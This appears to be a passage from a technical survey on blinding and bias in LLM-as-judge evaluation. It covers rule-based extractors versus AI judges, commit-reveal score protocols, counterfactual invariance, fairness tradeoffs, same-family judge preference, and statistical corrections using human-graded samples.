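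Xiao and Yu's search experiment shows the problem with a rule that can't record that an agent declined to answer. Asked who directed a fictional symposium, an agent replied that one source named Maren Morrow and another named Ines Ashdown. Ashdown was correct, so a rule that looked for that name would find it, although the agent hadn't chosen between the two.

To test their graders, Xiao and Yu wrote 330 responses of 11 kinds, each designed to be correct, incorrect or a refusal to choose. All seven AI judges they tried marked at least 96.7% of the responses correctly, and six made no mistakes. The rule extractor marked 63.3% correctly because it could not return "no choice". These figures depend on how many refusals the test included, so they don't measure the rule's accuracy on real responses.

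Models differed widely in how often they gave real refusals. In one of the experiments, Claude Opus 5 declined to choose in about 3% of trials and GLM-5 in 89%, so a rule that mistook refusals for answers would make far more errors on GLM-5.

### Are a rule's mistakes equal between conditions?

An experiment that compares two conditions for the same model is more likely to meet the assumption, because the model's formatting habits are present in both. Xiao and Yu varied whether the first search result supported the right answer or a wrong one. For nine of the ten models, they detected no difference in how often the model declined to choose. The exception was Opus 5, which declined in 4.5% of trials when the misleading document came first and 0.5% when it came second. For most models, refusals would therefore cause a rule to make about as many errors in one condition as in the other, although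 the estimates are imprecise and don't rule out a difference of 10 percentage points for several models.

The rule they actually used for wrong names sometimes counted an agent as adopting the wrong answer when it hadn't. With the help of a language model, they checked 155 responses, many of them chosen because they looked likely to cause trouble, and found 20 such mistakes. In one kind, the agent favoured the right person by first name but mentioned the wrong person's full name. Removing the 20 cases reduced the measured effect of document order on Opus 5 from 26 points to 23. The effect was still clear, but an error of 3 points would matter a great deal to someone trying to detect a 4-point bias in a judge.

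In the same study, full graders accidentally became impoverished ones when they were judging some long answers, because they read only the first 2,000 characters. When Xiao and Yu had all 342 affected answers graded again in full, 35 grades changed. This mistake would have affected a condition more if it made agents write longer answers.

Park and colleagues tested the assumption most directly. They used a GPT-5 judge to compare models that answered at once with models that reasoned first, and wanted to know whether the judge had distorted the comparison. For the 227 problems whose answer is a whole number, they wrote fixed rules to extract the final answer. The rules extracted an answer from 74.1% of 95,072 responses, and the result matched the judge's verdict for 99.31% of those.

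The judge accepted 351 answers that the rules rejected, and rejected 132 that the rules accepted. Almost all the disagreements came from two rules that took a number from an answer-like phrase or from the last line. In a typical disagreement, the rule had picked up an intermediate result from a long calculation, while the judge had read the final answer. When the model put its answer in a marked box or wrote only the answer, the rules and the judge disagreed on only 20 of 44,982 responses.

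Agreement was about half a percentage point lower when models reasoned first. Park and colleagues traced this to the error-prone rules, which supplied 46% of the extracted answers with reasoning and 26% without it. Among answers that were in a box or stood alone, agreement was 99.96% with reasoning and 99.95% without. The judge therefore treated the two conditions alike where the rules were reliable, although the rules as a whole did not treat them alike.

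If the conditions were equally large, an overall disagreement rate of 0.69% would mean that the two graders' gaps between conditions differ by at most 1.4 points. That is small compared with the tens of points by which reasoning raised many models' accuracy, but the limit applies only to responses in which the rules found an answer.

The other 25.9% could matter much more. Suppose they were spread evenly between the conditions and the rules counted them all as wrong. If the judge accepted all of them in one condition and none in the other, the two gaps could differ by about 27 points. Such an extreme split is unlikely, but the strength of this check still depends more on the 74.1% than on the 99.31%. The rules also don't cover the 112 problems whose answers are not whole numbers, which take more judgment to grade.

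### When the graders measure different things

Sometimes a rule and a judge disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) had eight models respond to statements expressing social stereotypes. In one part of the study, each response had to include a choice and an explanation. A program extracted the choice, and three AI judges classified whether the explanation endorsed the stereotype.

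The choice and the explanation gave different readings of bias in 34.2% of 7,959 responses. One reading alone showed bias in 31.2% of responses and the other alone in 3.0%, so their overall rates of bias differ by 28 points. A model forced to choose between two sentences may pick the stereotyped one because it is more familiar, then explain that the stereotype is unfair. Gan and colleagues therefore treat neither reading as the truth. The correction formula would be meaningless here because it assumes that the rule imperfectly measures the same thing as the judge.

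Extracted choices can still settle questions about choices. Gan and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with each statement, using five equivalent wordings. The choice changed across the wordings for 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. This figure comes from the choices alone, so it can't be the result of a judge's taste in explanations. Random variation accounts for part of it. In a smaller comparison, 10.5% of choices changed across three different wordings and 6.3% changed across three identical requests.

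A grader that sees very little may also disagree with one that sees more because it lacks evidence it needs, like the judges in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that could not see the mathematics problem. The paper calls these judges blind, but in a different sense from blind grading, because the missing information is relevant to the grade.

How much this lowers accuracy depends on the task. The classifier that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained without the questions was 97.3% accurate on multiple-choice tests, against 97.7% with them, and its accuracy on mathematics was the same either way. On questions about a passage of text, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 84.2%. If a judge and a grader that sees very little disagreed about the effect of a prompt on such questions, the grader's missing evidence would explain the disagreement as well as the judge's bias would.

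### Checking the assumption

Researchers can check whether a rule's mistakes are equal by having people mark a sample from each arm separately. If sensitivity or specificity differs, they can correct each arm before comparing them:

true rate = (rule's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the second row of the physics table, the rule passes 45% of solutions with the new prompt and 26% without it. Using the right sensitivity for each arm gives 0.40 / 0.80 = 50% and 0.21 / 0.70 = 30%, which recovers the true gap of 20 points and the judge's bias of 4 points.

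The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 correct solutions from each arm, the margin of error on a difference between sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.75 is about 11 points, so the check could easily miss the difference that made the judge's bias vanish. With 400 from each arm, the margin is about 5.5 points.

The people who mark the sample could have the same prejudices as the judge. Hasan and Lwowski reduced this risk by splitting the work. Their readers saw the question, options and response, but not the answer key, and recorded only which option, if any, the model had chosen. A program could then compare that choice with the key. Two readers agreed on 38 of 40 MMAD responses, and an AI judge doing the same job agreed with the human label on 127 of 130. Hasan and Lwowski estimate that the procedure takes about one person-day per test.

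Dropping every response that the rule can't parse can introduce a bias of its own. Suppose the new prompt makes the chatbot ramble whenever it can't solve a problem, and the rule can't parse the rambling responses. Dropping them would remove mostly wrong answers, and only from the new prompt's arm. Researchers should at least report how many responses the rule could parse in each arm, and how the result changes if they count the others as wrong.

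Because of these errors, a grader that sees very little is much better at confirming a large effect than at measuring a small bias. In the Korean exam study, the judge's marks for GPT-5.1 rose from 8.8% without reasoning to 93.2% at the model's highest reasoning setting. Even the extreme error of 27 points would leave most of that improvement. But in the physics example, a ten-point difference in the rule's sensitivity was enough to hide the judge's bias of 4 points.

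## What guarantees of blindness are achievable?

Nobody can currently guarantee that a grader reading ordinary prose can't tell who wrote it. Researchers can make weaker guarantees, such as that they never gave the grader the author's name. If the grader sees only a reduced version of the text, researchers can also guarantee that the score reveals no more about the author than that version does. The table lists five guarantees, roughly from weakest to strongest.

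| Guarantee | What it promises | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label was never supplied | Nothing in the prompt states the hidden attribute | The published prompt is the one the researchers used | The text gives the attribute away |
| Scores were fixed before identities were revealed | Nobody changed a score after learning whose text it was | The grader had no earlier access to the identities | Someone leaks the identities early, or the text does |
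| Named guessers did no better than a stated level | Those guessers could not recover the attribute from the tested texts | The grader is no better at guessing than they were | A better guesser succeeds |
| Scores were stable on tested counterfactual pairs | Changing the tested cues moved the scores by no more than a stated amount | The edits changed the cue and nothing else | The grader responds to a cue that nobody tested |
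| The grader is a function of a restricted input | The score carries no more information about the attribute than the input does | Nothing else reaches the grader | The restricted input reveals the attribute |

A guarantee lower in the table doesn't always include those above it. For example, a grader might see every author's name and still give stable scores.

### Fixing scores before revealing names

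Outsiders usually have to trust researchers who say that they hid the names. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, designed a commit-reveal protocol that lets outsiders check part of this claim. It has four steps:

1. The judge reads an answer without its author's name and chooses a score.
2. The judge's software combines the score with a salt, which is a secret random string, and computes a hash of the two. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The software records the hash on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter.
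3. Once the hash is on the ledger, the software representing the answering model reveals which model it is.
4. The judge's software submits the score and the salt. A program on the ledger recomputes the hash and, if it matches, records the score as verified.

The salt is necessary because there are so few possible scores. Without it, anyone could hash every possible score and see which one matched.

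A matching hash proves that the score didn't change after the commitment, but not that the judge was blind when it chose the score. The protocol relies on the judge's software to withhold the name until the hash is on the ledger, and a dishonest operator could first have the judge grade the answer privately with the name showing. Pardasani and Singh suggest adding trusted execution environments, secure hardware that can show which program it ran. They acknowledge that a judge could still infer authorship from an answer's style. No ledger can prevent that, and leading models can already recognise one another's open-ended writing.

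Pardasani and Singh tested whether names affect scores by having three models answer 58 questions, half factual and half about politics or personal preference. Seven models scored the answers with and without the name of the model that wrote them, and no model scored its own answers. On the political questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave GPT OSS 120B 1.56 points more when it saw the name. On questions about the chip war, two judges gave the Indian model Sarvam M 7.00 and 5.20 points more when they saw its name. Names made little difference on factual questions.

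This is weak evidence, as the researchers partly concede by calling the study a pilot. They tested 18 pairings of a judge with another model's answers. The name had a statistically significant effect in two of the 18 pairings across all the political and preference questions, and in one across the factual questions. If names had no effect, about one in 18 would be significant by chance, and none of the three results remains significant after a standard correction for running 18 tests. The Zurich study of statements attributed to people of different nationalities is better evidence that a stated author can change a verdict.

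### When a guesser fails

A guesser's failure to recover a hidden attribute is most convincing when researchers test the guesser on new texts, and separately among texts of equal quality. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain why both precautions matter. They study medical images, but the reasoning applies to texts. If a method removes an attribute from one set of data, a simple guesser trained and tested on that same data may fail by construction, so its failure isn't evidence that it would fail on new data.

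Testing all the texts together can also hide a leak. Suppose half of each group's essays are good, and a stock phrase appears in every good essay from group A, every bad essay from group B, and nowhere else. The phrase is equally common in both groups, so its presence or absence alone doesn't help anyone guess the group, but someone who also knows whether the essay is good can identify the group every time.

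A grader assesses quality, so it may be able to combine the two clues. If it adds a point for the phrase, the groups' average scores stay equal, but good essays from group A outscore equally good essays from group B. Neither a guesser that looks only for the phrase nor a comparison of average scores would reveal this bias.

### Scores that stay the same when the text changes

A judge that gives all texts the same score would pass every test with counterfactual pairs. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured both how often seven judges' verdicts stayed the same after a harmless edit and how often they changed after an edit that should have changed them.

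The judges assessed whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. A harmless edit might reorder the clauses, while an edit that mattered might change "may improve performance" to "substantially and consistently improves performance". Human annotators decided which edits made a claim less justified. With the judges set to be about equally stable, their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Anyone who reports the first figure as evidence of blindness should also report the second.

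The ideal behind such tests is counterfactual invariance. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define it as f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)), where f is the score and X(a) is the text as it would be if the attribute had the value a and everything else were unchanged. A grader with this property would give a Korean speaker's essay the same score as the essay that student would have written as a native speaker of German. Nobody can observe that second essay, so no collection of real essays can prove that a grader has this property.

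Veitch and colleagues instead prove what pattern an invariant score must show in data that people can collect. The pattern depends on how the data arose. For example, a critic's opinion of a film shapes the review. If a program that predicts star ratings from reviews is invariant to genre, its predictions must therefore be unrelated to genre among reviews with the same number of stars.

Helpfulness votes work differently because readers cast them after reading the review. A review's tone and its number of votes may be linked because some products attract both cheerful reviewers and generous voters. If the link arose this way, and not from how the reviews were selected, a prediction that is invariant to tone must be unrelated to tone across all reviews. Training a grader to meet the wrong condition may discard useful information without making the grader invariant. Even the right condition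 is necessary but not sufficient, since a grader that meets it may still respond to the attribute in individual texts.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, turn measured stability into a guarantee about probability. They alter a batch of answers, for example by reformatting one of them, and measure how far the judge's scores move. Then they shrink all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. The adjusted scores M satisfy

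Pr[‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ] ≤ δ

where D is the original batch and D′ is a randomly altered version. In words, the probability that an alteration moves the scores by more than τ is at most δ. With four older judges and a test of 500 questions, they achieved τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, and the adjusted rankings had correlations of 61% to 99% with the originals.

The guarantee applies to one batch and one way of altering it. It covers an unmeasured bias only if that bias is no larger than the measured ones. The researchers also have to use a limited number of alterations to estimate how far the scores move, and if the estimate is too low, the true probability can exceed δ.

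A more basic problem is that shrinking the scores reduces real differences along with the bias. Suppose good formatting adds 1 point to a score and better quality adds 2. If the spread of scores shrinks to a quarter, formatting adds 0.25 and quality adds 0.5. Changing the formatting then moves the scores less, but formatting has as much influence on the ranking as before. The noise doesn't help with this. The theorem sets a maximum amount of noise, and Feuer and colleagues note that using less makes the scores more useful.

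### Restricting the input

Restricting what the grader sees gives a guarantee that holds against any guesser. Suppose a program reduces each physics answer to its final number, and the grader sees only that number. Anyone who has the number can run the grader on it and get the score, so nobody can learn more about the author from the score than from the number alone.

This is the data-processing inequality. With A for the hidden attribute, R for the restricted input and S for the score, it says

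I(S; A) ≤ I(R; A)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells someone about another. The inequality holds however capable the grader is and whether or not anyone understands how it works. A grader that never receives the style of an answer can't respond to it, even unconsciously.

The guarantee fails if anything else about the author reaches the grader, such as a file name or the order of the answers. Telling the grader to ignore style doesn't count as a restriction, because the grader still receives the style.

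The inequality limits how accurately a grader can guess the author, but the limit may be high, since even a plain list of claims can reveal who wrote it. When the input is very simple, researchers can calculate that limit. Suppose a strong model answers 80% of questions correctly and a weak one 50%, each model wrote half the answers, and the restricted input is only "right" or "wrong". Because the grader sees nothing else, its best strategy is to guess "strong" for every right answer and "weak" for every wrong one, which is correct (80% + 50%) / 2 = 65% of the time.

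The earlier formula linking guesses to scores then limits the gap between the models' average scores to 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit equals the real difference between the models, 80% − 50%. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) proves a similar limit for any decision made from a restricted input.

*LEACE* (2023) gives a method for removing an attribute from embeddings so that linear classifiers, which predict from a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers, can't detect it. The paper proves that a linear classifier trained by standard methods does no better than a constant guess if and only if the average embedding is the same for every value of the attribute. It also gives a formula for the smallest change to the embeddings that makes these averages equal.

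Groups with the same average embedding can still be told apart. Suppose the embedding is a single number, which is 0 for every text from group A and either −1 or +1, equally often, for texts from group B. Both averages are 0, but checking whether the number is 0 identifies the group every time. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to calculate the change, and it is useful only if the grader works from the altered embedding and does not read the essay itself.

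### The price of equal scores

If a restricted input carried no information about the writer's group, every group would get the same scores on average. When the groups differ in quality, those scores must be wrong for some writers.

Suppose 60% of group A's essays and 40% of group B's deserve to pass, and a grader passes the same share of both groups. If it passes 50%, it must wrongly fail at least 10% of group A's essays and wrongly pass at least 10% of group B's. The table shows the smallest possible error rates for other pass rates.

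| Share passed in each group | Minimum errors in group A | Minimum errors in group B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 20 points |
| 60% | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| 70% | 10% | 30% | 40 points |

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general rule. If a yes/no grader passes both groups equally often, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the shares that deserve to pass:

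error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |60% − 40%| = 20 points

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 10% or more. Using a better model or hiding the group more effectively cannot avoid this. Letting the pass rates differ by 5 points lowers the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates only to 15 points.

A grader that passes two groups at the same rate can be accurate overall and still make many errors in the smaller group. Suppose one writer in ten belongs to group B and the grader passes 60% of each group. It could be wrong about only 2% of all essays, but with every error in group B, one in five of that group's decisions would be wrong.

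Equal average scores also conflict with score invariance. Suppose a fair grader gives good essays an average of 8 and weak ones an average of 4, whichever group wrote them. If 60% of group A's essays and 40% of group B's are good, the group averages are 6.4 and 5.6. Adding 0.8 points to every score in group B would make the averages equal, but group B's essays would then outscore equally good essays from group A. He et al. prove that this conflict is unavoidable for any score that reflects quality when quality and group are associated.

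They also show the conflict in chest X-rays. Their models had to detect a collapsed lung, and the hidden attribute was a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in about 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After they applied LEACE, the models detected collapsed lungs less accurately, yet an attacker could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis.

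He and colleagues then removed the differences associated with the tube separately within each diagnosis. This recovered most of the lost accuracy for linear models, and among cases with the same diagnosis, the tube was about as detectable as it had been after LEACE. To copy this approach, a grader's developer would need texts labelled for both quality and group.

The sensible target is therefore invariance at fixed quality. For a yes/no grader, this means that deserving essays pass at the same rate in both groups, and so do undeserving essays. Fairness researchers call this equalized odds, and *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses it as an alternative to equal pass rates. If 60% of one group's essays and 40% of the other's deserve to pass, a perfect grader meets this standard by passing those percentages.

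Equalized odds has its own drawback when the grader is imperfect. Suppose the grader passes 90% of deserving essays and 10% of undeserving ones in both groups. About 93% of the essays it passes from group A deserve to pass, but only 86% of those from group B. An employer relying on the passes would be misled more often about group B, even though the grader treated equally good essays equally. Zhao and Gordon cite a proof that this conflict arises for any imperfect grader whenever the groups differ in the share of essays that deserve to pass.

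To check invariance at fixed quality, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the grader. If they used the grader's own scores, essays of "equal quality" would have equal scores by definition, and every grader would pass. Answer keys and automated tests are good outside measures where they exist. For open-ended essays, the measure usually has to come from human markers.

Human judgments can depend on surface features too. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that simple programs reading only surface features could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections for testing judges, including 67% of the human votes in one collection. Guessing would be right about half the time. A judge could therefore agree with such labels fairly often without assessing quality.

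### Remedies that don't require blindness

Researchers can also leave the grader unblinded and limit the harm from its bias. One simple option is to exclude contestants from judging. K-Bench would have had a different winner without the grades that one contestant gave.

Even when no model judges its own answers, a judge may still favor answers from other models in its family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had judges from four open model families compare answers by models from the same four families. No judge assessed its own answers, but each family's answers still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other judges. The effect didn't shrink when the researchers adjusted for the verdicts of people who couldn't see where the answers came from. That adjustment is imperfect, because the two people involved agreed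 on only two-thirds of the pairs.

A safer rule therefore excludes every judge in the same model family as a contestant. But a test that includes models from all the leading companies would then have few strong judges left, and those might favour a contestant trained on their output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* instead recommends a panel of judges from different families, which dilutes each family's bias without removing it.

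Researchers can check such a panel by recalculating the results without each contestant's related judge. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, did this for the 11 of its 25 models that shared a developer with a judge. The top model stayed first, and the old and new rankings correlated at 0.945. Removing a lenient judge lowers every model's score, so the researchers compared each affected model's drop with the drop for models from other families when the same judge was removed. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel models' outputs are, also found no sign of self-preference in its ranks, but notes that this kind of check misses score differences that don't change the ranks.

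None of these steps removes a bias that all the judges share, but a human-graded sample can. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) proposes accepting that judges are biased and correcting for it statistically. People grade a random sample of the texts, and researchers subtract the judge's average error on that sample from its overall result:

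corrected pass rate = judge's overall pass rate − (judge's pass rate on the sample − people's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose an AI judge passes 70% of 2,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 200, the judge passes 72% and human graders pass 64%. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high on that sample, so the corrected rate for the 2,000 answers is 62%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples. Researchers can make this correction without knowing whether the error came from the judge recognising the author or favouring the formatting.

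Adding the judge's grades to the human grades also makes the estimate more precise. If the judge and the people disagree on 12% of the sample, the margin of error is about 5 points, compared with nearly 7 points for the 200 human grades alone. Very small samples work badly, and the software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 human-graded items. In that paper's simulations, the corrected tests kept false alarms at about the intended rate even when the judges had several biases at once.

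To save money, researchers may want to measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct the results for every model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge's pass rate using its sensitivity and specificity, and shows that the correction can stay unbiased on a new set of answers under an assumption about the judge. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the assumption is that the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is right. This is invariance at fixed quality, so reusing the error rates assumes that the judge has no self-preference or stylistic preference.

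Fiedler tested what happens when the assumption fails, using Mistral Large as the judge to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions had known answers, which replaced human grades. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
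| Separate correction for each model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge scored Qwen well ahead, and applying the same correction to both models made this error much worse. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity on Gemma's answers added up to only 0.09 more than random verdicts would give, compared with 0.38 more on Qwen's. Correcting each model separately put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and the 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points did not include the true value. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ greatly between models.

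Comparisons between two experimental conditions or two groups of writers also need a human-graded sample from each. The human graders need to be blinded too, because any bias in their grades carries over into the correction.

A statistical correction also fixes only averages. It can show that a grader marks Korean speakers' essays half a point too low on average, but not which essays lost a full point and which lost nothing. An examiner who added half a point to every Korean speaker's mark would raise some marks too much and others too little. The examiner would also be using the writer's group to set the mark, which blinding was supposed to prevent.
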